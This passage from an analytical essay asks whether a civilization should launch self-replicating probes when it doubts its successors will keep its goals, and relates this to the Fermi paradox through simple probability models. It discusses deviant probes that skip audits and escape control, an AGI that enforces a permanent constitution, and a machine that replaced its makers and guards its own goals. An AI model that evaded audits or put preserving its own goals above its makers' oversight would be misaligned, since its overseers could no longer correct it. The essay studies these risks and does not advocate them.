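But the companies could control their agents in ways that an originator could not. Employees needed supplies, a way to send their money home and eventually a passage back. When one control failed, the directors could try another and see the results within a few years. This let them keep self-interested agents in partial order. An originator would have to start with agents that need no such control, because it could do almost nothing to restrain a distant agent whose goals had drifted.

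The history is also very short. The English company's 233 years of voyages cover about nine human generations, while crossing the galaxy by short hops would take 10,000 generations of probes. The company's delays were also short, since two years is 8% of a 25-year human generation. In an expansion with 200-year generations, 8% is 16 years, the time it takes to send a question to a colony 8 light-years away and receive the answer. By that measure, the trading companies tested control over distances shorter than a probe's first hop.

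## Whether an originator in doubt would refrain from expanding

An originator that doubts its successors can refrain from expanding only until its first launch, because afterwards the probes go on building more probes. *Cosmological thinking* (2010) recounts the best-known exchange on whether a civilization would launch them at all. Tipler had claimed that self-replicating probes were so logical and economical that any advanced civilization would use them. Carl Sagan and William Newman answered in 1983 that any species intelligent enough to build them would also see how dangerous they were.

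### The case for staying at home

Sagan and Newman worried about exponential growth. They calculated that one probe's descendants could turn the galaxy's entire mass into copies of themselves within 2 million years. The probes wouldn't have to replicate quickly. A 443-ton seed, the size in Freitas's design, would match the mass of 100 billion Suns after about 118 doublings, or one every 17,000 years. Nearly all of that mass is in stars, which machines built to mine asteroids couldn't use. The growth would therefore stop much sooner, but it would still be a catastrophe for anyone living in the galaxy.

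Wiley describes two dangers in Sagan and Newman's argument: a mutation might turn the probes against the homeworld, or it might free them from every limit on reproduction. He replies that Sagan and Newman imagined a reckless civilization only slightly ahead of ours, while Tipler's supporters imagine a very advanced one whose probes are brilliant. He argues that if we can't imagine a group of wise and brilliant humans devouring the galaxy, we shouldn't expect it of such probes either. This is a fair answer to the fear of mindless machines eating everything. It is a much weaker answer to milder drift, since competence didn't stop the captains of the English East India Company from spending years pursuing their own profit.

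Sagan and Newman also doubted that old civilizations would want to travel. Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017) quotes a passage in which they imagine a society of immortals. It would need stricter population control than a society of mortals, and its members would be safer at home than on a starship. If this caution were heritable, natural selection would reinforce it, but only among those who stayed. Once a few had left, their descendants would settle the new stars, and Hanson's race for the frontier would favour boldness.

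Hanson later described how a civilization might stop that race before it began. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that people have enforced norms on one another since they lived in foraging bands, and that the groups enforcing them have kept growing. He thinks a much stronger world government is likely in the coming centuries. It might manage economic competition, population and value drift. Independent colonies would threaten all of this, because a colony that ignored the rules could outgrow those that followed them. Colonies would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government.

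The authorities would therefore want either to ban colonies or to control them tightly. Hanson doubts that tight control would work, since distant colonists couldn't share in government without slowing every decision. A single lasting escape from control could also undo all the successes, and that danger would grow with the number of colonies, the distances between them and the power of their technology. So he thinks our descendants may forbid settlement beyond some manageable limit. He also speculates in the post that aliens behind some UFO sightings have enforced such a ban for millions of years, but his argument about governments doesn't depend on this.

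An escape would have far worse consequences according to Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). Spreading out protects a civilization from local disasters such as asteroid impacts, but it also multiplies the groups that could cause a galaxy-wide disaster. A colony might release self-replicating weapons or set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Stone guesses that self-replicating weapons are certainly possible and would have a 75% chance of ending a galactic civilization. Stone also guesses that vacuum decay has a 50% chance of being possible, and that a civilization would have no chance of surviving it.

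Let p be the chance that one star system starts such a catastrophe in a given century. With n systems and t centuries, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If p is one in a trillion and people live at 100 billion stars, they should expect a catastrophe about every 1,000 years. Keeping the total risk below 1% for a billion years would require p to be at most 10^-20. Stone concludes that a catastrophe is effectively certain however small p is.

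That follows only if p stays constant, or at least doesn't fall too fast. If p started at one in a trillion and halved every century, the 100 billion systems together would have about an 18% chance of ever causing a catastrophe. The formula also assumes that the systems act independently. Stone accepted in a follow-up post that if every system ran the same program, the chance would be very close to either 0 or 1. An originator that could keep its successors aligned would therefore have little reason to worry about how many there were. The argument gives an originator more reason to fear failed alignment, but it doesn't show that alignment must fail.

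Stone wants a ban on interstellar travel until someone designs a government that could prevent these catastrophes. That government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or avoid. It would also have to know every route to disaster, watch for anyone taking one and be able to stop them, which Stone admits is close to a description of God. The follow-up is less certain about the threat itself, putting the chance that such risks are real and could destroy a galactic civilization anywhere from 20% to 70%, depending on the day.

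An AI-assisted discussion paper from 2026, which has not been peer reviewed, claims that expansion would stop by itself because of a "relativistic alignment tax". Local centres would develop different aims, the effort needed to correct them would grow faster than the territory gained, and the civilization would stop growing long before it filled the galaxy. The abstract asserts that the effort grows this way but gives no equation for it.

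Such a curve follows if the resources needed to supervise a colony are proportional to its distance from home. In the galaxy's disc, the number of colonies grows with the square of the radius, so the total resources needed grow with the cube. Doubling the radius then brings four times as many colonies but requires eight times the resources, and at some distance a new colony takes more resources to supervise than it is worth. This limit applies only to supervision from home. If each colony carries its own safeguards, the resources needed per colony stay roughly constant at any distance. The limit also wouldn't stop deviants, who wouldn't spend any resources on supervision.

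### War between colonies

Sagan and Newman assumed that deviants would be dangerous to the civilization that launched them, but for most deviants the homeworld would be a poor target. The nearest empty star would be undefended and easier to reach, while the home system would have had the longest time to build up its industry. The home system would also usually have plenty of warning. If a deviant 10,000 light-years away turned back at a tenth of light speed, a radio message about it could reach home 90,000 years before it did. At 99% of light speed, the warning would shrink to about a century. A deviant would be a more serious threat if it arose early and close to home, or if its descendants had taken over a large region.

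Torres, a philosopher who writes about existential risk, argued in 2018 that the colonies would at least be dangerous to one another. Settlers would evolve into many posthuman species with different bodies, cultures and religions, and no central power could keep the peace among them. They would live in what Thomas Hobbes called "warre", a condition in which everyone fears attack even when nobody is fighting. Torres expected enormous suffering and concluded that humanity should not colonize space.

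The astronomer Milan Ćirković, one of Sandberg's co-authors on dormant civilizations, replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He argues that aggression and territoriality come from natural selection, and that minds that no longer evolve biologically would lose them. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects other causes of war to dominate.

This is the weakest part of Ćirković's reply. Selection doesn't need biology. In the models of competition at a frontier, it could act on machines as soon as some of them spread faster and passed on whatever made them faster. Ćirković relies on selection himself a few pages later. Torres had pointed out that a powerful mind could have almost any goal, and Ćirković answers that a machine devoted to making spaceships would quickly defeat one devoted to making paperclips, so the spaceship-maker's values would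 fill the universe. The same process could favour a machine that was good at taking its neighbours' stars.

He is more convincing about the practical side of war. An interstellar expedition would face long delays and have only the resources it carried, while the defenders would have a whole system's resources and a much better view of the battlefield. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Billions of undefended stars would be available elsewhere. Hanson likewise assumed that a settled star is easy to hold. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems are strongly defence-dominant, meaning that defenders usually beat much stronger attackers, the first owners could in principle keep them indefinitely. Some systems might change hands through trade or gifts, but the final distribution would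 still depend heavily on the initial one.

This would make a worried originator's home more secure against deviants, but any region it lost to drift would stay lost, because it couldn't easily take that region back.

In the 2025 post, Stone expected attackers to win. Countries take centuries to build, yet nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour, and Stone assumed that destruction would keep this advantage over building as technology improved. The follow-up instead predicts that basic physics will favour defenders, though it says the size of their advantage is hard to determine. The size matters because Ćirković's points about plunder apply to an attacker that wants to capture a system, but have little relevance to one that only wants to destroy it.

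Ćirković calculates that destroying the Milky Way by pulling all its stars apart would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, as much energy as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release, and that the stars would need at least ten million years to disperse. But someone could end a civilization without destroying its galaxy, by sending machines to inhabited planets one at a time. Vacuum decay would not need such a supply of energy once it had started, though Ćirković regards it as pure speculation.

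A large enough attacking force could also overcome a defensive advantage. If a defended system can hold off an attack backed by the industrial output of a thousand others, it is safe from any single neighbour, but not from a million hostile systems that combine their forces. Deviants that won a large enough part of the frontier could assemble such a force, unless they quarrelled among themselves.

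Distant successors might not need to attack. Ćirković suggests that movements eager to spread their beliefs would need fewer resources to send radio signals and self-reproducing software than to send fleets. He takes this as a reason to expect less violence, and thinks that resistance to bad ideas will improve as defences against computer viruses have. But if an originator cares mainly about its goals, a persuasive message could change them without any physical damage. The message would arrive without warning, because no warning could travel faster than it. An originator that stopped listening would be safe from such messages, but it would also stop hearing about its colonies' mistakes.

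Deviants could also harm an originator that never hears from them again, if it cares about what happens far away. If it forbids mining living planets, for example, a descendant that mines one has broken the rule even if the originator never finds out. The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt argues in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) against starting any effectively irreversible colonization, including by self-replicating probes, until somebody has demonstrated robust constraints on the suffering it could cause. Torres similarly feared that, with so many descendants, some would run simulations full of minds in agony. Ćirković objects that Torres counts the bad simulations but not the good ones, and adds that animals will go on suffering on planets that nobody visits.

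### A worked choice

How much these harms should weigh depends on how likely they are. Let staying at home be worth 0, and let an expansion whose successors stay aligned be worth 1. If the successors become deviants instead, the originator gains nothing and suffers a harm H. With a chance p that they stay aligned, expansion is worth on average

p − (1 − p) × H

This is above zero if H is less than p/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, expansion is worthwhile when H is below 9. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody knows p.

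Whether H could reach 9 depends on what the originator values. If it cares equally about every settled star, losing its home to deviants would be only one hundred-billionth as bad as settling the galaxy would be good. Only harm on a galactic scale, such as astronomical numbers of suffering minds, could bring H near 9. If it cares mainly about its own survival, distant colonies are worth little to it, and losing its home could be thousands of times worse than a successful expansion would be good. Sagan and Newman's warning best fits this kind of originator.

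However, staying at home may be worth less than 0. Ćirković points out that a species that renounces colonization leaves the galaxy to others, and that even if humans are the first intelligent species here, a later one could take everything. Hanson concedes that a civilization that banned expansion would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expanding one, though he thinks such a meeting could be a billion years off and easy to ignore.

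Suppose a rival has a chance r of taking the region if the originator stays at home, and would do as much harm as deviants. Suppose also that expanding would keep the rival out. Staying at home is then worth −r × H, and the originator should expand if H is below p/(1 − p − r). A 5% chance of a takeover by the rival raises the limit on H from 9 to 18. Once r reaches 10%, expanding is better however harmful deviants would be, because staying at home is at least as likely to lead to the same harm.

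An originator might also value descendants who think for themselves. Ćirković comes close to this view, holding that free choice is valuable in itself and treating diversity as its result. If independent descendants are worth v even after abandoning the original goals, the limit on H becomes p/(1 − p) + v. The table gives the limits for a rival with a 5% chance of arriving and, separately, for v = 0.5.

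| Chance that successors stay aligned | Expand if H is below | Limit with a rival | Limit if independent descendants are worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | none | 99.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 18 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.61 |

The possible rival matters most to an originator that is already confident. Valuing independence hardly changes the limit for such an originator, but raises it more than fivefold for one that gives its goals only a 10% chance of surviving. An originator in serious doubt therefore has to ask whether it would be pleased, on the whole, with descendants that pursued their own goals. If so, it can expand without solving alignment.

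The rival is the more doubtful addition. It might take better care of the galaxy than the originator's successors would, a possibility that Ćirković credits to the risk researcher Seth Baum. And if aliens could start the kind of catastrophe that Stone fears, it would reach the originator whether or not the originator had expanded, so the risk would count equally against both options and the limit would return to 9. Two civilizations that each treat the other as a rival could also push each other into expanding when both would have preferred to stay at home.

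What the figure of 0.9 means depends on how deviants cause harm. If the harm grows with the number of deviants, 0.9 is the share of colonies that stay aligned, which over 10,000 generations allows one wrong founding in about 100,000. If a single deviant is enough to cause the full harm, as Stone fears, 0.9 is the chance that none of 100 billion foundings goes wrong, which allows only about one in a trillion. In the second case, an originator can improve its odds by founding fewer colonies.

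### How far to go

To see how many colonies might be best, suppose that each one adds 1 to the civilization's value and that the home system is worth B. Each colony also has a chance q of someday starting a catastrophe that destroys everything. With n colonies, the expected value is

(B + n) × (1 − q)^n

This is highest when n is about 1/q − B. If q is one in a million and the home system is worth the same as any colony, the best number of colonies is about a million. By Barlow's count of nearby stars, they would fill a sphere some 400 light-years in radius.

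The chance of losing everything would then be 63%, which few governments would accept. To limit it to 10%, the originator would have to stop at about 105,000 colonies, within roughly 190 light-years. An originator that valued its home above a million colonies would found none. For most values in between, Stone's premises support limited expansion better than a complete ban. If catastrophes stay local, the formula doesn't apply and the originator doesn't have this reason to stop.

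An even smaller civilization could stay in contact. Colonies within 10 light-years would get an answer from home in 20 years at most. Ćirković considers delays of years or decades comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people live much longer. He thinks only delays of millennia would have some of the effects Torres predicted. A civilization of this size would also survive the death of its sun.

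A civilization that settled only a few nearby stars would not stay close together without effort, because stars move. Stars near the Sun typically move at tens of kilometres per second relative to it. At 30 kilometres per second, a colony's star could drift 10 light-years away in 100,000 years and 100 in a million. Colonies founded close enough to supervise would scatter across the galaxy unless their inhabitants kept moving to nearer stars.

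Each colony could also launch probes of its own. Kowald expects demand for probes that explore neighbouring systems, but none for probes that can reproduce indefinitely. Yet he also writes that a probe would be more useful if it could build telescopes and power stations at its destination, and that a machine capable of this would need only the right blueprints to build another probe. An originator that settled a few neighbouring stars would thus have given several distant groups nearly everything they needed to go farther.

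An originator in doubt could let its probes replicate but limit how often. A generation counter would stop the probes in which it worked, but any probe whose counter failed could keep replicating. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) answers Sagan and Newman by proposing slow replication that allows audits. It predicts that an advanced AI would choose this because it would see uncontrolled replication as a major risk. Slow replication would give auditors near home time to act before a fault had spread. But a thousand light-years out, the auditors would be successors themselves, and a deviant that skipped the audits would reach the next star before those that complied.

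An originator could also explore without settling. If its probes still copied themselves, this would avoid very little of the risk, because goals would pass through as many founding events as before. Probes without factories to build copies are much safer. If such a probe's goals drifted, it could send home false reports or damage whatever it found, but it would have no descendants. Valdes and Freitas found that these probes also report sooner than replicators when exploring near home.

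Building every probe at home would be expensive, whereas Tipler argued that with self-replicating probes the originator would have to pay for only the first few. A home factory that launched 1,000 probes a year would need 100 million years to send one to each of 100 billion stars. This is a hundredth of the galaxy's age, so a civilization that wanted only knowledge could do it if it were willing and able to keep the same project going for that long.

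An originator that wants to use the stars as well as visit them has to consider full expansion with fixed goals. Forethought outlines a permanent constitution whose founders would give an AGI the goal of enforcing it and the power to do so. A stored original, like the judges in *AGI and Lock-in*, would check the working systems for drift. Forethought compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the American constitution. Each colony could carry such a system, but it would still be uncertain how far the system might drift as it learned in isolation. If settled star systems are easy to defend, the originator would have little chance to repair a mistake in the constitution after launch.

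### Keeping everyone at home

All the limited policies require somebody to enforce the limit. To be 99% sure that nobody escaped during the 2 million years that a galactic crossing takes, an originator would have to keep the chance of escape to about one in two million per century. That is about as demanding as keeping 99% of lineages intact across the galaxy, which would allow one wrong founding in a million.

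An early launch would be hard to hide. Freitas's 443-ton seed, traveling at a tenth of light speed, would have about 2 × 10^20 joules of kinetic energy, roughly a third of what humanity now uses in a year. But a civilization that captured all the output of a Sun-like star would collect that much in half a microsecond. As a civilization grew richer, more of its people could afford a launch, and each launch would be harder to notice. A reader of Hanson's post similarly pointed out that North Korea has the strictest emigration controls of any country and still loses people every year.

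A government could meet this standard only with very reliable enforcers that kept their goals for as long as the ban lasted. It would probably use Forethought's constitutional AGI or something like it, with the same error correction, stored judges and tests that an aligned colony would need. These would be easier to maintain at home than in a distant colony, because independent inspectors would be light-hours away instead of light-years, the enforcers' goals would not have to pass through a single spacecraft, and other enforcers could replace one that failed. So a civilization might be able to maintain a ban before it could build trustworthy colonies, but it would need to have solved much of the same problem.

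An originator that banned expansion would also have to watch everyone capable of building a probe. Ćirković finds such control repugnant. He argues that if diversity leads to war, as Torres claimed, governments would have to suppress it on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach. He adds that the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to impose uniformity. This is a strong reply to Torres, who objected to diversity itself. It is weaker against Hanson's ban, which could in principle let people live however they liked as long as they didn't leave, although the surveillance would still be severe.

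If the originator can't be sure that its values will last in the colonies, it also can't simply assume that future governments at home will still want the ban. Hart imagined a contemplative people near Vega who had no wish to travel, but whose descendants a thousand years later might. An originator that stays at home avoids only the successors that would be beyond its reach, and still has to trust the rest.

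If the ban failed, the first people to leave would be those who had rejected the originator's rules. They would send probes that carried their own goals, perhaps in a hurry and without any safeguards. In the worked choice, these rebels take the place of the alien rival. If the ban has a 10% chance of failing and the escapers would do as much harm as deviants, an originator with a 90% chance of keeping its successors aligned does better to expand first, however large the harm. A ban makes sense only if it is more reliable than the probes would be, or if the originator expects to settle the region itself before the rebels could.

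A temporary ban would require less of an originator than a permanent one. Waiting 10,000 years would add only 0.5% to the time an expansion takes to cross the galaxy, while a launch may be impossible to undo. Stone and Peppiatt argue for restraint until certain conditions are met, not necessarily forever. Stone adds that one early launch need not end the ban, because later ships may be fast enough to overtake it. If a ship left for a star 10 light-years away at 1% of light speed, one that left 500 years later at 10% would arrive 400 years before it. Pursuers could not overtake rebels this way if the rebels' ships were just as fast.

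The originator would still need to decide when to stop waiting. It would need three million tests to show that fewer than one founding in a million goes wrong, but it could run many at a time in its own asteroid belt, cutting off contact with each test colony for a full 200-year generation. These tests would remove much of the uncertainty about the first founding, but they couldn't reproduce how 10,000 generations of learning would affect the last one unless they ran for as long as the expansion itself would take.

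## What the absence of visible probes shows

The galaxy looks empty so far, as it would if every civilization that doubted its successors had stayed at home. It would look just as empty if no other civilizations had arisen, and almost as empty if small probes had spread everywhere without our noticing.

### How much anyone has searched

The firmest observation is that nobody has dismantled the Earth. Searches for very large structures elsewhere are also fairly informative. A Dyson sphere, a set of solar collectors surrounding a star, would give off the star's energy as infrared heat. Ellery reports that several searches of infrared satellite data found no Dyson spheres, although dust around some stars gives off a similar glow. Astronomers also looked for galaxies full of such collectors and found no obvious cases, according to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*.

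Small probes are much harder to rule out. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, considered probes 1 to 10 metres across that make no attempt to hide. Let f be the fraction of a region that people have examined closely enough to notice one. By their formula, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the region is empty by

1 / (1 − f)

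The table uses their rough estimates of f and starts from even odds.

| Region | Fraction searched by 2011 | Chance that it holds no probe |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0.7 or more | at least 77% |
| Moon | at most 0.5 | at most 67% |
| Mars | at most 0.1 | at most 53% |
| Asteroid and Kuiper belts | at most 0.001 | 50% |

The searches had barely changed the odds that the asteroid belt contains probes. Better maps of the Moon and Mars are of limited help, because a 10-metre spacecraft looks much like a boulder of the same size from orbit. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu suggest looking for objects with an unusual temperature or composition.

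Few people have looked for probes on purpose. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) lists telescope searches near the Earth in the early 1980s, which found nothing, and one study of photographic plates from the 1950s. *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) rates the completeness of Solar System searches as "extremely low", even though existing instruments could carry out many of them. *A glint in the eye* (2021) points out that plate tectonics would destroy the traces of an ancient visit to Earth within millions of years.

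A replicating probe would leave behind mines and factories as well as its own hull. Ellery expects traces of asteroid mining to be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes. But he thinks the Moon would be the best base for manufacturing, and that nuclear reactors built there would have left telltale ratios of thorium to isotopes of neodymium and barium.

### Why drift alone can't explain the silence

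Deviant successors would be at least as visible as aligned ones. If a probe's goals change but it keeps replicating, its descendants still settle new stars, mine asteroids and give off heat. Hanson's race for the frontier would favour the deviants that used up the most resources. If the originator had told its probes to stay hidden or to leave living planets alone, the probes that broke those rules would be deviants. Drift among expanding civilizations should therefore increase the activity visible in the sky.

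Drift could explain the absence of visible probes only if civilizations foresaw it and stayed home, or if it stopped their probes from replicating. The second explanation requires drift to stop a large share of new colonies from replicating. Suppose each replicating colony founds k others, each with probability z of replicating. The expansion is certain to die out only if k × z is no more than 1. If each colony founds three others, as in Ellery's 24-generation expansion, at least two-thirds of new colonies would have to fail to replicate. If each could found 990, as in the example based on Barlow's survival figures, the share rises to 99.9%.

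The worsening tools Kowald describes could explain the absence of visible probes, because every lineage would fail after about the same number of generations. A change of goals is less likely to explain it, since it would affect different lineages at different times and in different ways. Lineages that kept replicating would spread to the stars the others had left empty.

### One exception is enough

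The remaining possibility is that civilizations refrain. Suppose that N civilizations could have sent replicating probes here, and that each refrains throughout its history with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none expands is p^N. For this to be one half,

p = 2^(−1/N)

With 1,000 civilizations, p has to be 0.9993, so each can have only a 0.07% chance of ever expanding. If p were 0.99, ten would expand on average, and the chance that none did would be one in 23,000. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord similarly argue that self-destruction would do little to resolve the paradox if it stopped only 99% of civilizations.

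The 0.9993 chance that a civilization never launches a probe also has to account for every faction and every change of government. If each civilization lasts a million years, its chance of launching in any one century can be no more than about one in 14 million. This is Hart's argument about motives expressed in numbers. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), astronomers looking for the waste heat of alien industry gave the name "monocultural fallacy" to the mistake of applying one culture's motives to all cultures.

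Brin argued in *The Great Silence* (1983) that spacefaring species "or their machine surrogates" should pervade the galaxy if travel between stars is possible at modest speeds. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) credits him with the principle that one civilization sending probes is enough, however many others decide against it.

In 2018 Carl Shulman raised a similar objection to the idea that civilizations stay at home because colonies are too far away to repay the investment. He argued that this explanation requires civilizations to converge to an extreme degree. He also thought that colonies could yield large returns by sending home research results and other information, and that a probe travelling at a tenth of light speed could cover its energy costs within decades, even at today's interest rates.

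Shulman's investors profit only if the colonies honour their claims, and he thought ensuring this might require extraordinarily stable artificial intelligence. An originator that expected the colonies' goals to drift couldn't count on these returns. But some sponsors might find a mission worthwhile even if the colony didn't keep the originator's goals. Shulman noted that a large government might value a colony as a new trading partner, and that rich people might pay for a mission in order to go themselves.

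### Expansion between galaxies

The exception need not come from our own galaxy. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, a preprint, modelled expansions that cross from one galaxy to another. A galaxy becomes "infected" when an expansion starts there or arrives from outside, and from then on it produces no observers like us. The model has three parameters: the rate λ at which expansions start in each galaxy, the speed u at which they spread, and the earliest time at which they can start. For a given speed and starting time, the infected fraction of the universe today is

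f = 1 − e^(−kλ)

Here k depends on how long expansions have had to spread and on the volume of space from which an expansion could have reached a typical galaxy. That volume grows with the cube of the expansion's speed, so expansions that are ten times faster can be about a thousand times rarer and still have the same effect.

| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Expansions needed to fill half the universe by now |
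|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | one per 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | one per million galaxies |
| Close to light speed | 4.5 billion years | one per billion galaxies |

The earlier start allows 4.5 billion years for technology to appear, about as long as it took on Earth. The later start adds 2.8 billion years before that for rocky planets to form. If a given value of λ fills half the universe, a value ten times higher fills 99.9% of it.

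Restraint would therefore have to be far more uniform than the calculation for 1,000 civilizations suggests. If each galaxy had produced one civilization able to expand, and one in a million of those civilizations had expanded at a tenth of light speed, half the universe would now be full, assuming the earlier start. If each galaxy had produced 1,000 such civilizations, it would have been enough for one in a billion to expand at that speed.

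Kipping bases his result on our existence, not on a search of the sky. It therefore constrains only expansions that would prevent observers like us from arising. The result is consistent with aligned probes having passed through the Solar System if they were instructed to spare living planets, but not with deviant probes that ignored those instructions having done so.

Our existence may also be weaker evidence than it seems. In an infinite universe, some gaps would remain even if expansions had filled 99.999% of it, and everyone like us would live in a gap. Kipping accepts that, on this reasoning, we can infer little about f from our existence. Another approach gives more weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist. If civilizations and expansions become more common together, the number of observers is proportional to λ × e^(−kλ), which is highest when expansions fill about 63%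 of the universe. On that view, many civilizations elsewhere have expanded. Kipping notes that philosophers haven't agreed on how to reason about such cases.

### A reason that every civilization shares

The figure of 0.9993 and Kipping's thresholds both assume that civilizations act independently. But a reason that applied to all of them could correlate their choices. Whatever its biology or politics, any originator that wanted its goals to last would have to trust successors it couldn't supervise. If keeping goals intact over thousands of generations is impossible, advanced civilizations might all discover this, just as they would discover the same mathematics. A machine that had replaced its makers would have the same reason to hesitate to expand, provided it had goals of its own to protect.

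Let q be the chance that such a reason exists and holds everyone back. Otherwise, each civilization refrains independently with probability p, as before. The chance that none expands is then

q + (1 − q) × p^N

If q is 5%, the chance that all civilizations refrain is at least 5%, however many there are. If their choices were independent and p were 0.9, the chance that 1,000 civilizations all refrained would be practically zero. A shared reason is therefore an answer to Hart and Shulman, because it leads civilizations to the same choice without requiring them to have similar minds.

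A shared reason to stay home would still have to restrain every civilization, and civilizations that agreed about the danger could make different choices. One that valued independent descendants might welcome drift, and Shulman's Locusts wouldn't mind it as long as their successors kept expanding. If each of 1,000 civilizations independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of expanding despite the shared reason, the chance that all of them stayed home would be 37%. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, the chance that all stayed home would again be one in 23,000.

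A ban on leaving also needs enforcers that keep their goals. This explanation therefore works best if civilizations can achieve alignment within a single star system but not between stars, and if nearly all of them care enough about that difference to act on it.

### Explanations without an alignment problem

The simplest alternative is that civilizations are very rare. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that, given how little anyone knows about the origins of life and intelligence, it was never unlikely that we would be alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe. This can be true even if the expected number of civilizations is high. Suppose there is an even chance that the galaxy has produced 2,000 other civilizations and an even chance that it has produced none. The expected number is 1,000, but there is still a 50% chance that no one else in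 the galaxy ever existed to send probes.

Expanding civilizations may also exist but not have reached us. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) assume in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that life has to pass through several very unlikely stages, or "hard steps", before it can expand. The chance that it has done so by time t then grows as t^n, where n is about 6 in their middle estimate. On this assumption, humanity has appeared surprisingly early. They explain this by supposing that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, so a species like ours can only appear before they arrive.

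Hanson and colleagues estimate that such civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. We see none because they expand at more than half the speed of light. If one set out a billion light-years away at 90% of light speed, and the universe were not expanding, its light would reach us only about 110 million years before its frontier did. It would therefore already occupy most of the places from which anyone could see it.

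The same model shows how common restraint would have to be. In Hanson and colleagues' middle estimate, there must be more than 10,000 non-expanding civilizations for every expanding one before we should expect even one other civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy. Expecting one to be active now requires a ratio above 10 million, if each lasts a million years. Either restraint or extinction might account for such ratios. The model's main weakness is its hard-steps assumption, which Kipping notes other researchers have strongly challenged.

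A third explanation is that expansion is quiet. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, a preprint drafted with AI assistance, independent researcher Sergey Ivliev argues that any civilization able to run automated industry in space would have good reason to send backups of itself to other stars. In his example, 10-kilogram probes travel at 1% of light speed, each needing about as much energy as a square kilometre of solar collectors gathers in a few hours. With limited replication, they could establish between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. The outposts would use little power and rarely communicate.

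Ivliev's main claim is that no civilization able to send probes arose within reach of us, because we couldn't expect every such civilization to refuse to send them. He doesn't think probes are already here. He argues that backups make sense whenever the chance of a catastrophe at home, multiplied by the value of surviving it, is greater than the resources they require. This leaves out the harm that backups could do if their values drifted, which is what a doubtful originator would worry about.

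Quiet expansion also depends heavily on alignment, because every outpost has to keep obeying the limits on its growth. If one founding in a million produced a misaligned outpost, founding a billion outposts would produce about 1,000 misaligned ones, and any that began to replicate without limit could make the expansion visible. Staying undetected for millions of years would therefore require either very faithful successors or misaligned ones that also stayed quiet.

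### What would favour restraint

More silence can't show whether civilizations are restrained or rare. Suppose that, before anyone looked, there was a 30% chance that no other civilization had arisen within reach and a 70% chance that 1,000 had. If 1,000 had arisen, suppose there was a 5% chance that a shared reason held them all back, and that otherwise at least one would have expanded visibly. The initial probability of restraint is then 3.5%. Silence raises it to about 10%, but also raises the probability of rarity from 30% to about 90%. The ratio between the two stays the same because silence is equally likely in either case.

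Finding old civilizations that had stayed at home would change that ratio. One example would be a Dyson sphere that had surrounded a single star for millions of years while neighbouring stars remained untouched. Its builders would have had ample energy to launch probes, so several such cases would be strong evidence of restraint. A civilization that had only just invented radio would be much weaker evidence, since it might expand later. Even with an old civilization, we would probably need to read its records to learn whether it feared its successors or had no interest in travel.

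If a probe found in the Solar System could not copy itself, that would suggest its makers wanted to explore but chose not to replicate, especially if they clearly had the technology to do so. The remains of a replicating factory would show that at least one civilization had not refrained from replication, and would also be evidence against civilizations being extremely rare. If a thorough search of the Moon and asteroids found nothing, quiet expansion would become less likely, and both rarity and restraint would become more likely.

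In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009), Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that civilizations which grew too fast and collapsed could have left detectable remains. Ruins across many neighbouring systems, all ending at a similar distance from one star, would suggest that something had stopped replication, as in Kowald's model. We would have to rule out worn-out tools and exhausted resources before attributing the halt to value drift.

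Evidence from distant galaxies could also count against universal restraint. Hanson and colleagues suggest that if expanding civilizations change their regions only subtly, astronomers might see the borders as large circular arcs in the sky. Finding simple life that arose independently of life on Earth would weaken one argument for rarity, that life seldom begins. This would make restraint somewhat more likely, along with every other explanation that allows for many civilizations and the possibility that a later step makes civilizations rare.

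If researchers on Earth found a way to keep a machine's goals intact through thousands of generations of learning and redesign, older civilizations could presumably have found it too, and fear of goal drift would no longer be a reason for all of them to stay at home. A proof that no such method exists would make it more likely that they shared this fear, but it would not stop a civilization that was willing to let its successors change.
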